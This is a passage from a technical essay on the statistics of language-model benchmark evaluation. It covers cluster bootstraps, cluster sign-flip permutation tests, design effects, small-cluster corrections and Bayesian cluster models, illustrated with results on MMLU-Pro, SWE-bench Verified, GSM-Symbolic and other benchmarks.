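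The argument for the factor of three carries over, because each weight has a mean square of 2 and the product of k weights therefore has a variance of 2ᵏ − 1. Variation that belongs to one factor, such as differences between judges, counts about once. Variation specific to a pair of factors counts about three times, and variation specific to a combination of three counts about seven times. Judges' disagreement about particular items, the largest source of variance in Messing's experiment, belongs to a pair of factors. Tripling it matters little if there are many item-judge pairs and the items or judges also differ overall.

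Owen and Eckles demonstrate the method on 18 million Facebook comments, comparing their length between American and British users. The three factors are the person commenting, the person who shared the link and the link itself. The two countries differed in every version they tried, but the intervals were much wider when they reweighted the links too. One link had almost 687,000 comments, so ignoring links as a factor greatly overstated the precision of the estimated difference.

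The theory assumes that no single level of a factor accounts for much of the data, which fails with only three judges. If each judge's weight is 0 or 2 with equal probability, a convenient choice, then all three get a weight of zero in one redraw out of eight, and no data remain. Exponential weights avoid the empty redraws, but three judges are still too few to support conclusions about judges in general.

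### Run numbers are usually only labels

Runs are normally nested within items rather than crossed with them as wordings are, even though a score matrix has a column for each run. The third run of one item and the third run of another have only the number 3 in common. An analyst could therefore renumber each item's runs at random without losing any information, whereas each wording must keep the same label across all items.

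Zhou and colleagues checked this on their programming problems. The five runs of each problem were separate requests in one batch job, and the average pass rates for the five run numbers differed by at most 1.4 points, well within chance variation. This check cannot detect slow drift during the job, because the provider may have processed the requests in any order. It also cannot detect a disturbance that affected all five runs equally.

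Resampling run numbers as columns in the pigeonhole bootstrap does little harm when there are many runs. With 100 independent items and 16 runs, it gives a standard error of 3.7 points instead of 3.6. Resampling runs as the outer level of a nested bootstrap is riskier. *GraSP* (2026), a paper on combining skills in AI agents, draws three runs from three and then draws tasks within each drawn run. If it draws tasks separately for each run, the procedure divides the variance between tasks by three, as though every run had used different tasks.

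For a single model's score on 100 independent items, with three runs and the variances from the constructed example, this procedure gives a standard error of 3.3 points, while the true value is 4.0. *GraSP* applies its bootstrap to differences between two methods on the same tasks, where task difficulty largely cancels. The procedure also overcounts run noise, so the interval for a difference could be too wide or too narrow. Resampling whole tasks, each with its three runs, avoids both errors.

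Run numbers become a crossed factor if they identify a shared batch. For example, if the third run of every item took place on one afternoon on one faulty server, all those runs share that fault. If the claim extends to other days and servers, the analyst should then resample batches and items separately. Three or four batches are too few to do this well.

### What the software redraws

Chandrahas's Python library, evalci, implements the cluster bootstrap as `cluster_ci(scores, clusters)`, which resamples whole clusters using the labels in the second argument. The library's example uses these labels to group repeated samples of the same item. On the constructed benchmark, item labels would give a standard error of about 3.4 points and template labels about 9.2. Which labels are appropriate depends on the claim, and the function can't determine this from the scores alone.

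The library's `compare` function gives a bootstrap interval for the mean paired difference in two models' item scores. Chandrahas describes no cluster labels for this function, so it suits independent items. If items share templates, the analyst can subtract one model's item scores from the other's and pass the differences to `cluster_ci` with template labels.

The paper does not describe a bootstrap for crossed factors, but the pigeonhole version takes only a few lines of code. In Python, if `scores` is a complete table with items as rows and wordings as columns, and `rows` and `cols` hold the randomly drawn row and column indices, then `scores[np.ix_(rows, cols)].mean()` gives the mean of one resampled table.

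## Permutation tests and the labels that may be swapped

When two models answer the same items, a permutation test can swap their scores separately on each item, or together on all the items of a passage or template. The two versions can give very different p-values from the same data. The right version depends on the null hypothesis, because two models can have equal averages without being equally good at every item.

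Permutation tests began with experiments in which the researcher shuffled the labels. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, retell Ronald Fisher's example from 1935. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so the random order guarantees that someone who is guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. On a benchmark, nobody decides at random which model gives which answers, so only the null hypothesis can justify swapping the model labels.

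### What a swap does to the gap

Let dᵢ be model A's score on item i minus model B's, with each score averaged over the item's runs. Swapping the two scores turns dᵢ into −dᵢ. An item flip tosses a separate coin for each of the n items, so the gap in the shuffled data is:

shuffled gap = (1/n) × Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

This averages zero over all the patterns of swaps. The coins are independent, so the products εᵢεⱼ for different items also average zero, and only the squares remain:

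variance under item flips = (1/n²) × Σ dᵢ²

A cluster flip tosses one coin per cluster and reverses all of its differences together. If D_g is the sum of the differences in cluster g, the same argument gives:

variance under cluster flips = (1/n²) × Σ D_g²

Each D_g² is the sum of the squared differences in the cluster, plus a product dᵢdⱼ for every ordered pair of different items. Miller's clustered standard error includes similar products, but measures each difference from the mean instead of from zero. If differences within a cluster tend to have the same sign, the products are mostly positive, and flipping whole clusters spreads the shuffled gap more widely than flipping items separately.

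In the six-item comparison from the first section, model A led by 0.28. Item flips give the shuffled gap a standard deviation of 0.17, and passage flips give 0.23. Model A's lead comes from four extra correct answers on the first passage and one on the second, so flipping whole passages can only produce leads of 5, 3, −3 or −5 answers. Two of these four are as large as the real lead in absolute value, so the p-value is 0.5, compared with 0.19 for item flips.

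These standard deviations should not be used to build a confidence interval. As Ritzwoller and colleagues point out, the spread under sign flips reflects the average squared difference rather than the variance around the mean, so a real gap inflates it. The ordinary standard error of the six-item gap is 0.13, compared with 0.17 from the sign flips.

### Identical models

The sharp null hypothesis is that both models have the same distribution of scores on every item. It is natural to test this when a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper, or a provider moves it to new hardware, and someone wants to know whether anything has changed.

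Under the sharp null, both models have the same success rate pᵢ on item i. Each model's score is pᵢ plus its own run noise, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only noise. A difficult passage lowers both models' scores on all its questions but doesn't change the average difference. If the runs are independent, the differences are independent too, and item flips are valid even though the items share passages.

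In the constructed benchmark, one model's item scores have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.71 within templates and a design effect of 7.4. The difference between two identical copies of that model on an item has a variance of 0.12/16 + 0.12/16 = 0.015. The template effects cancel in the difference, so none of this variance lies between templates and the design effect of the differences is 1.

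The test is then exact, which means that its false-positive rate is at most 5% for any number of items. The proof goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952, and Dutz and Zhang (2025), in *Limitations of randomization tests in finite samples*, give a short version:

1. Under the null hypothesis, every pattern of swaps produces a table that was as likely to occur as the real one.
2. Rank all the patterns by the size of their gap. The test rejects the null hypothesis only for patterns in the top 5%.
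3. Swapping scores in a table that already contains swaps leads to another pattern in the same set. The ranking is therefore the same whichever of these tables the evaluator happened to observe.
4. Within every such set, at most 5% of equally likely tables lead to a rejection, so the overall rate is at most 5%.

With many items, a computer can only sample the patterns. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the test remains valid if the analyst includes the real arrangement in the sample. With 9,999 random patterns plus the real one, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,000.

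The proof works for any statistic, so a test for any change in a model need not use the average gap. If a new version gains on some templates and loses on others, the changes cancel in the average, but the sum of the squared template totals, Σ D_g², would still be unusually large compared with its values under item flips.

Independent runs are essential here. If an evaluator puts a passage and all its questions into one prompt, a single chance misreading can spoil several answers, and the score differences within a passage are correlated even if the two models are identical. A server fault that affects one model on a batch of neighbouring items has the same result. In either case, the analyst should flip the model labels for whole passages or batches, so that items with shared noise stay together.

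### Different models with equal averages

Two different models almost never satisfy the sharp null. Ritzwoller and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey's complaint that it is foolish to ask whether two effects differ, because they always do "in some decimal place". Readers of a leaderboard want to know which model is better on average, so the relevant hypothesis is the mean null, under which the two models have equal average scores over the population of clusters but may differ on individual clusters.

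If the models are strong in different subjects, their score differences on questions about the same passage tend to have the same sign, as in the first section. Pairing removes the effect of difficulty the models share, but not the effect of their different strengths.

Item flips break up these runs of same-signed differences. They give the shuffled gap a variance of about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single difference. The true variance of the gap is larger by the design effect, which here depends on the ICC of the differences. The test therefore compares the gap with a standard error that is too small by a factor of √(design effect). In a large sample, its false-positive rate is the probability that a standard normal variable lies more than 1.96/√(design effect) from zero:

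| Design effect of the differences | False positives in a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 7.35 | 47% |

The last row uses the constructed benchmark and two models with unrelated success rates, because the differences then have the same ICC as a single model's scores. If the success rates correlate at 0.75, as in the earlier comparison, the design effect is still 6.4 and the false-positive rate is 44%.

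### Ten templates, twenty points either way

A smaller disagreement between the models also causes trouble. Take 10 templates of 10 items. On half of all possible templates model A is 20 points better, and on the other half model B is 20 points better, so their averages are equal. The differences have a variance of 0.20 within a template. The variance between templates is 0.2² = 0.04, which gives:

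- ICC of the differences = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20) = 0.167
- design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.167 = 2.5
- standard error under item flips = √(0.24/100) = 4.9 points
- true standard error = √(0.04/10 + 0.20/100) = 7.7 points

When the model labels are swapped separately for each item, a gap reaches significance at about 9.6 points. Gaps that large occur in about 21.5% of such benchmarks, usually because seven or more of the ten templates happen to suit the same model.

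These results are false positives only for the mean null. The two models differ on every template, so rejecting the sharp null is correct, but the rejection does not show that one model is better overall.

If model A is truly one point better on average, item flips make model B appear significantly better in about 8.6% of benchmarks, compared with about 1.8% when the test uses the correct standard error.

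Swapping even smaller units, such as single answers, causes a similar error. With 16 runs of each item per model, an analyst could pool the 32 answers to an item and randomly reassign them to the two models. This is valid under the sharp null, but under the mean null it removes most of the real difference on each item from the shuffled data. In the version of the constructed benchmark with 100 independent items, the true variance of an item's difference is 0.075 when the models' success rates correlate at 0.75. Shuffling single answers gives a variance of only 0.017, so about 35% of tests on equally good models would be significant. The analyst should therefore swap all the runs of an item together.

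### Flipping whole clusters

The cluster sign-flip test keeps the shared differences together:

1. Choose the cluster that suits the claim, such as the template for a claim about new templates.
2. Subtract model B's score from model A's on every item, and add up the differences in each cluster.
3. Add up the cluster totals. Dividing the result by the number of items gives the gap in mean score.
4. Flip the signs of the cluster totals in every possible way, or in a large random sample of ways that includes the real one, and add them up again each time.
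5. The p-value is the proportion of patterns in which the sum is at least as far from zero as the real sum.

With the ten templates above, this gives the shuffled gap an average variance of 0.006 under the mean null, which is the true variance. Software that flips single items can run the test if it receives one total per cluster instead of item scores. When clusters differ in size, totals weight every item equally, whereas cluster averages would test a different mean.

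The number of clusters limits how small the p-value can be. The p-value is smallest when every cluster favours the same model, because the only other sign pattern that gives an equally large gap is the one with every sign reversed. With G clusters there are 2^G sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2^G, or 2^(1−G). This minimum is 0.0625 for five clusters and 0.031 for six, so a test at the 5% level needs at least six clusters. With exactly six, the result is significant only if all six favour the same model, however large the gaps are.

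### The symmetry that flips require

The cluster test is exact if clusters are independent and each cluster's total is as likely to be +x as −x, for every x. The sharp null guarantees this symmetry when the two models' runs are independent, but the mean null only guarantees that the totals average zero.

The template example is symmetric because gains and losses of 20 points are equally common. Suppose instead that model A is 5 points better on 90% of templates and 45 points worse on the other 10%, perhaps because it mishandles one kind of question. The models' averages are still equal, but a benchmark of ten templates has a 35% chance of containing none of the bad ones. If it contains none and run noise is negligible, all ten totals favour A and the p-value is 0.002. The false-positive rate is therefore about 35%, even though the analyst flipped whole templates, which is the right unit.

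This problem shrinks as the number of clusters grows. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that sign flips become valid in large samples for any distribution with a mean of zero and a finite variance. The false-positive rate can approach its nominal level slowly when the distribution is this lopsided, and it would still be about 11% with 50 such templates.

Dutz and Zhang prove that no set of reversible changes to the data can give an exact test of a zero mean when the observations may take more than four different values. Even a cluster of two right-or-wrong items has five possible totals, from −2 to 2, so an analyst who tests for a zero mean with sign flips is not overlooking an exact test of this kind.

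A mean difference of zero does not generally imply that differences are symmetric about zero, but it does when each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per item. Each difference is then −1, 0 or 1, so its mean is zero only if −1 and 1 are equally likely. If the items are also independent, randomly swapping the two models' labels within each item gives an exact test of either null hypothesis.

In this case the test depends only on the items where exactly one model is right. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software deployment tasks, compared an engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 with the same model working alone on 25 tasks. The results differed on seven tasks, and the engineer did better on six of them. Of the 2⁷ = 128 patterns of signs, 16 are at least as lopsided, so the p-value is 0.125.

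Kotawala gives a larger example from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion with 10,042 questions. Only Gemma-7B was right on 295 questions, and only Llama-3-8B was right on 249. The exact p-value is 0.054, while the usual large-sample approximation gives 0.049. In simulations with independent items, all five tests that Kotawala tried had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. For such data, the choice of test matters much less than whether the items are independent.

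### Approximate symmetry

With few clusters, an analyst cannot rely on results that assume many clusters. Ivan Canay, Joseph Romano and Azeem Shaikh showed in 2017 that having many observations within each cluster can sometimes be enough. In the argument, as Ritzwoller and colleagues describe it, the analyst estimates the gap separately in each cluster. If each estimate averages many observations that are only weakly dependent, it is approximately normal and therefore approximately symmetric around its centre. Under a null hypothesis of no gap, that centre is zero, so sign flips are approximately valid even with few clusters, and even if the estimates are much noisier in some clusters than in others.

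The argument requires the true gap to be the same in every cluster, which is often false for templates. In the lopsided example, adding items makes each template's estimate more precise, but the estimates converge to +5 and −45 points, so the false-positive rate would stay at 35% even with unlimited items.

The method suits data in which each cluster contains repeated measurements of the same gap. Suppose an evaluator runs two models on the same fixed items for eight days, and answers given close together in time are weakly correlated. Each day's gap averages many answers and estimates the same quantity, so the evaluator can flip the signs of the eight daily gaps. The smallest possible p-value is 2^(−7), or about 0.008.

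### Studentized permutation tests

EunYi Chung and Joseph Romano dealt with a different failure, in which the swaps are valid for only part of the null hypothesis. According to *Randomization tests of copula symmetry* (2019), the symmetry holds approximately in Canay, Romano and Shaikh's setting, while in Chung and Romano's it holds exactly in some cases covered by the null hypothesis and not even approximately in the others. Item flips fit Chung and Romano's setting, since they are exact for identical models but can fail badly for different models with equal averages.

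Chung and Romano's main example compares two separate groups. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model was trained on published questions, and compares its average on 20 new templates with its average on 80 published ones. The usual permutation test pools the 100 template averages and repeatedly splits them at random into groups of 20 and 80. The test is exact if both groups come from the same distribution, but the groups could have equal means and different spreads.

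If the template averages have a standard deviation of 0.30 in the new group and 0.10 in the published one, the true variance of the gap is:

0.09/20 + 0.01/80 = 0.0046

Shuffling mixes the groups, so each ends up with a blend of both spreads. In large samples, the effect is the same as dividing each variance by the other group's size:

0.09/80 + 0.01/20 = 0.0016

The permutation test would then be significant about 25% of the time when the means are equal. The two formulas agree when the groups are the same size.

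The remedy is to divide the gap by its estimated standard error (studentize it) and to recalculate both in every shuffle. In large samples, the ratio then has approximately the same normal distribution in the real and shuffled data, whatever the two spreads are. The test remains exact if the distributions are identical.

Ritzwoller and colleagues tested this on the log earnings of 50,742 American workers, after shifting the men's and women's figures so that both averaged zero. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 people with varying proportions of men. The ordinary permutation test found a difference too often, especially after they reduced the spread of the women's earnings. The studentized test found one about as often as it should.

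Studentizing does not change the p-value when the test flips the signs of equal-sized clusters. Flipping signs leaves the sum of the squared cluster totals the same, so a pattern with a larger gap also has a larger ratio. Studentizing therefore cannot fix the problem in the lopsided example.

Studentizing can correct the item-flip test if it uses the clustered standard error. By Chung and Romano's reasoning, the gap divided by Miller's clustered standard error is approximately normal under the mean null when there are many clusters, and the ratio computed after item flips has the same distribution. An ordinary standard error would not work because it ignores the correlation in the real data. Flipping whole clusters is usually simpler.

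### Fourteen families of deployment tasks

Ding and colleagues use the cluster sign-flip test to compare seven models on 136 tasks. The tasks require an agent to turn application code into a running service, and each model attempted every task once. The tasks are grouped into 14 families, such as writing configuration files from scratch or repairing failed builds, with 3 to 18 tasks in each. Because tasks within a family share structure, Ding and colleagues flip the sign of every score difference in a family together.

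The labels in each of the 14 families can be swapped or kept, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns. The original procedure drew 20,000 patterns at random, which is more than exist, and a later analysis checked all 16,384. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 75.0% of the tasks and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 52.9%, a gap of 22.1 percentage points. A gap at least that large appeared in 24 patterns, for a p-value of 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 72.8%, and its gap to Gemini 3.6 Flash had a p-value of 0.59.

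The families describe kinds of work, so a new edition of the benchmark might well contain the same 14. In that case the families are a fixed mix, and family flips are conservative. The lead over Flash-Lite is convincing whether or not the families are treated as fixed. The lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is three tasks, and item flips could not have made it significant either, because the p-value would have been 0.25 even if the two models had disagreed on only those three tasks.

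### DiagnosticIQ's two p-values

The earlier p-values for the two leading models on *DiagnosticIQ* come from paired t-tests, which give nearly the same p-values as sign-flip tests at these sample sizes. The t-statistic is 1.43 over 5,180 questions (p = 0.15) and 0.66 over 116 rules (p = 0.51), so the question-level test understates the p-value by a factor of about three.

The gap hardly changes, from 0.81 points when questions have equal weight to 0.86 when rules do. The standard error more than doubles, from about 0.6 to 1.3 points. This implies a design effect of about 5 for the differences, compared with the roughly 10 that the paper's confidence intervals suggested for a single model's score. Pairing removes some of the correlation within rules, but enough remains that a question-level test of two equally good models would find a significant difference almost 40% of the time.

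Neither p-value is below 0.05, so the choice of unit does not change the conclusion here. It does affect the paper's Elo ratings, which rank models by how often each one succeeds where another fails. The ratings' intervals, computed by resampling questions, appeared to give the leader a small but real advantage. The paper later notes that the ratings do not separate the top models, because the bootstrap resampled questions rather than rules. None of the comparisons among its four closest leading models was significant at the rule level.

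### Neighbours in the MMLU-Pro ranking

Kotawala's study of MMLU-Pro shows how much the correlation of differences can vary between pairs of models. It covers the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten, with the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time at the 5% level. To meet this condition, a gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for significance.

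The last two columns below follow from Kotawala's required sample sizes. The pairs are ordered by how closely the two models' scores correlate across questions.

| Ranks | Correlation of scores | ICC of differences | Design effect | Gap in SEs, questions independent | Gap in SEs, clustered by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 1.19 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.93 | −0.0003 | 1.00 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
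| 1 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 1.37 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.90 | −0.0002 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.75 | 0.0010 | 1.88 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.58 | 0.0029 | 3.52 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.49 | 0.012 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.45 | 0.0067 | 6.74 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The median ICC is 0.001, but the ICC varies with how strongly the two models' scores correlate. When that correlation is 0.90 or more, the score differences are almost uncorrelated within subjects. These models get nearly the same questions right, so they come close to satisfying the sharp null. When the correlation is below 0.6, the models have different strengths, and the ICC is as high as 0.036.

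Clustering raises the number of unresolved gaps from four to six. The 6.6-point gap between ranks 4 and 5 falls from 14.8 standard errors to 2.6, which still exceeds 1.96 but no longer counts as resolved. The 1.9-point gap between ranks 5 and 6 falls from 4.0 standard errors (p = 0.00006) to 1.6, which is not significant even at the 1.96 threshold.

For a claim about new questions from the same 14 subjects, four unresolved gaps is still the better figure.

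Kotawala repeated the analysis with other clusters. Random groups of questions left the count at four, as expected, and splitting every subject in half gave five. Grouping questions into four difficulty levels made all nine gaps unresolved. But those levels came from the ten models' own scores, and difficulty is a composition variable, not a source.

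## When there are few passages or templates

Resampling whole templates keeps correlated items together but leaves few units to resample. The constructed benchmark has 1,600 answers but only ten templates, so any estimate of how much templates differ is based on ten averages.

### A variance estimated from ten numbers

The true standard error for new templates is 9.7 points, but an analyst has to estimate it from the scatter of the ten template averages, which varies by chance. If template averages are normally distributed, the estimate will fall between 5.3 and 14.1 points on 95% of such benchmarks. When the ten averages happen to be unusually close together, the estimate is too low and the confidence interval is too narrow.

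The usual multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is right only if the standard error is known. Student's t distribution allows for the error in estimating it. With G clusters of equal size, the t distribution has G − 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows the true coverage of a nominal 95% interval that uses 1.96, and the multiplier that would give 95% coverage. The bootstrap column also reflects the cluster bootstrap's variance, which is too small by a factor of (G − 1)/G.

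| Clusters | Coverage with 1.96, unbiased variance | Coverage with 1.96, bootstrap variance | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 12.71 |
| 3 | 81% | 75% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 88% | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 92% | 90% | 2.26 |
| 25 | 94% | 93% | 2.06 |
| 50 | 94% | 94% | 2.01 |

These figures are for well-behaved clusters, and real ones can be worse. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain that intervals can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 very different ones, so they reject the common belief that 50 clusters are enough. In one simulation with 201 clusters, one of which held half the observations, a nominal 5% test gave false positives almost half the time. A benchmark that took half its tasks from one repository would have the same structure.

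### Qiu's test on real answers

Qiu measured these failures directly. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered each problem in a pool of 250 GSM-Symbolic templates 64 times. Qiu then simulated evaluations by drawing 100 problems and 16 of the attempts at each. Every draw had the same mix of difficulty levels, and only the number of templates changed. The true value was the score on the whole pool, so Qiu could check whether each interval contained it. These are the results of 1,000 draws from each design:

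| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that ignored templates stayed about 13.5 points wide across the designs, even though the real spread more than tripled. Resampling templates helped a great deal, but with ten templates the interval still missed the true score 15% of the time.

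That is worse than the 90% in the earlier table, and the difficulty levels may explain why. The ten templates are split four, three and three across the levels. If the bootstrap redraws templates within each level, as Qiu's discussion suggests, it underestimates the variance by a quarter in the level with four templates and by a third in the other two. The same normal theory then predicts coverage of about 85%.

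Qiu's other test used public results from 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task. Each simulated evaluation had 40 tasks from one to eight repositories. The repository bootstrap had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With two repositories, a percentile interval runs from one repository's average to the other's, so it contains the true score only if one average is too high and the other too low, which happens about half the time. With one repository, every redraw gives the same score, so the interval has no width.

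Treating the 40 tasks as independent still gave 83% coverage with one repository, far better than the cluster bootstrap, because repositories differ much less than templates do. The median intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.034 for repositories and about 0.74 for templates. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the standard deviation is only about 1.3 times as large as it would be with independent tasks, according to the design effect formula.

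### Corrections for a small pool

Before running an evaluation, a team can use the ICC to estimate how much precision it would lose by using fewer passages or templates. With an ICC of 0.74, the standard deviation for ten templates with ten problems each would be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times that for 100 templates with one problem each. Qiu measured a ratio of 3.52 on held-out data.

The formula was wrong about the comparison design because it ignored the limited size of the held-out pool. The design with 100 templates drew 40 of the pool's 85 standard templates and 30 of its 40 templates of the hardest type, without replacement. Two such draws share many templates, so their scores differ less than scores on entirely new templates would. Correcting for the fraction of the pool left undrawn raises the predicted ratio to 3.49.

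On SWE-bench Verified, only ten repositories have at least five tasks. Drawing eight of them leaves out a fifth, so the between-repository variance shrinks to a fifth of its usual size. Scores from these draws varied 4% less than scores on 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark, where each repository's share changes from draw to draw.

### Borrowing the correlation from a pilot

Ten templates give a poor estimate of how much templates vary, but other data may give a better one. Qiu estimated the ICC from a pilot with 15 seed questions that were not in the evaluation, then multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates, the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points became 3.4 × 2.77 = 9.4 points, close to the true spread of 9.2. The correct factor is 2.77 rather than 3.5 because the ordinary standard error is already calculated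 for an unlimited pool.

The widened intervals had 93 to 98% coverage on the GSM-Symbolic designs with fewer than 100 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, where ten earlier submissions served as the pilot, coverage was 94 to 95% even with a single repository.

The method assumes that the pilot and the evaluation have the same ICC. Qiu tested this assumption for one model on new GSM-Symbolic questions and for new submissions on the same SWE-bench tasks. On SWE-bench, the ICC ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of submissions, so the pilot value suits a typical submission but may be wrong for a particular one. An ICC from one model may not suit another model on another benchmark.

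A pilot can also use more model calls than it saves. The one for GSM-Symbolic needed 2,560 calls, while a full evaluation needs 1,600. A pilot is worthwhile when a team evaluates many versions of a model, or when earlier results are already public. Very small pilots give less accurate predictions. With six seed questions, the predicted ratio for ten templates was anywhere from 38% too low to 20% too high, compared with 11% too low to 16% too high with 15 questions.

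### Where the pilot failed: pass@16

For pass@16, the widened interval had only 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

Qiu suggests two causes. First, sixteen attempts at a problem give only one yes-or-no result for pass@16, so 15 seed questions produce a very noisy ICC. Using a pilot with 24 questions raised coverage with ten templates to 82%, which supports this explanation. Second, the simple widening factor may leave out features of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16. Qiu had no full prediction for pass@16 to test the second explanation, and recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

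### A good fit on MATH-500

Qiu uses MATH-500 as evidence that a good fit doesn't prove shared sources. The problems have no source labels, but each combination of subject and difficulty level forms a group, giving 35 groups.

In one design, each draw took all the problems from 12 groups, so some draws were much harder than others. The groups had an ICC of 0.40, and the formula predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times that of the comparison design. The measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the interval raised coverage from 58% to 95%, which would be the desired result if the groups were real clusters.

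Qiu then kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every draw, and ordinary intervals that ignored clusters had 99% coverage. The extra variation had come from changes in the test's composition, which a benchmark's designer can hold constant. An ICC is evidence about shared sources only if the analyst calculates it with the composition held constant.

### A Bayesian model of clusters

A Bayesian analysis brings in outside information in the form of a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before seeing the data. The result is a credible interval, which contains the true value with the stated probability if the model and the prior are right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this for small benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the multiplier of 1.96.)

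Their simulation of clustered questions works as follows:

1. Draw the model's overall accuracy θ from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a concentration d from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A small d makes clusters very different from each other.
3. Give each cluster its own accuracy, from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d, and generate right or wrong answers at that rate.
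4. Compute intervals by several methods and check whether they contain θ.

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on 200 datasets for each of 100 values of θ, at dataset sizes from 3 to 100. Normal intervals had poor coverage on small datasets, even with Miller's clustered standard error. Only the Bayesian interval based on the clustered model had the right coverage at every size. To compute it, they draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and weight each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed results. They then resample the values of θ in proportion to these weights and use the middle 95% as the interval.

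The Bayesian model had an advantage because its prior was the distribution that generated the data, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also generated data with other distributions of θ and with θ fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and coverage stayed close to ideal. But even the simulations with fixed θ drew d from the same exponential distribution as the prior, so they did not test the prior for the correlation between items.

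That prior is strong. The ICC is 1/(d + 1), which averages 0.60 under it. The prior probability of an ICC below 0.09, the rough value implied by Miller's figures for RACE-H, is about 1 in 25,000. With few clusters, the data may not outweigh the prior, and the interval for a weakly clustered benchmark could be far too wide.

The method gives a usable interval even when a model gets a perfect score, but the interval depends on the prior for the ICC. Suppose a model answers all 50 items from five templates correctly. The clustered standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no sampling error. With a uniform prior for θ, the lower limit of the 95% credible interval is 93% if the items are independent and 54% if items from one template always succeed or fail together. Fifty correct answers give only limited evidence about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.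 A prior based on ICCs from similar benchmarks is therefore better than a default one, and analysts should repeat the calculation with other plausible priors.

Bowyer and colleagues say they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method tailored to such clustered data. Economists and medical statisticians have several, although most of them are also less reliable with only a few clusters.

### Student's t and corrected standard errors

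The simplest remedy is to replace 1.96 with the t multiplier for G − 1 degrees of freedom. For the constructed benchmark, this widens the margin from 19 to 22 points, giving an interval from 38% to 82% if the standard error is estimated correctly. For the six-item matrix with two passages, the multiplier is 12.71 and the interval runs from −303% to 403%. That interval is too wide to be useful, but its width is appropriate because two passages provide almost no information about passages in general.

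*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* traces the idea to the statistician Jerome Cornfield, who in 1978 described two penalties for clustering, the design effect and the loss of degrees of freedom. The paper recommends t tests when there are fewer than about 40 independent units.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) applies both penalties to a test of self-training. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs, predicted their output and learned from the correct answers over three rounds. The exam had 889 programs from 25 templates, and Schröder repeated the training four times with different random seeds. A sign test that treated the programs as independent showed significant third-round gains in all four repetitions. With standard errors clustered by template and 24 degrees of freedom, only one of the four 95% intervals excluded zero.

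Clustering mattered much more than the t multiplier here. In one repetition, the third round gained 93 programs and lost 39, a net gain of 6.1 points. The standard error of that gain is 1.3 points if programs are independent, and about 3.9 under Schröder's clustered bound. The t multiplier for 24 degrees of freedom is only 5% larger than 1.96, and using it would not have changed any of the four verdicts. On a later exam with 2,340 programs from 78 templates, the third round's gain averaged 2.9 points over the four repetitions, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

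The t multiplier assumes that cluster averages are roughly normal and that clusters are similar in size. For unequal clusters, MacKinnon and colleagues find that a standard error called CV3 is usually the most reliable. The analyst leaves out one cluster at a time, recomputes the score, and calculates:

CV3 variance = (G − 1)/G × Σ (score without cluster g − full score)²

When a score is an average over clusters of equal size, CV3 gives the same answer as treating each cluster's average as one observation. It gives a dominant cluster more weight than the usual formula does. If a cluster holds half the items, leaving it out moves the mean by twice the deviation that the usual formula counts for that cluster, so its squared term is four times as large. CV3 can make intervals slightly too wide, and it can't make them reliable when one repository supplies most of a benchmark's tasks.

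### The wild cluster bootstrap

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for most regressions with clustered data. It keeps all the clusters in every redraw and changes the signs of their deviations:

1. Assume that the null hypothesis is true, and calculate each observation's deviation from what it predicts.
2. Multiply all the deviations in a cluster by the same random sign, +1 or −1.
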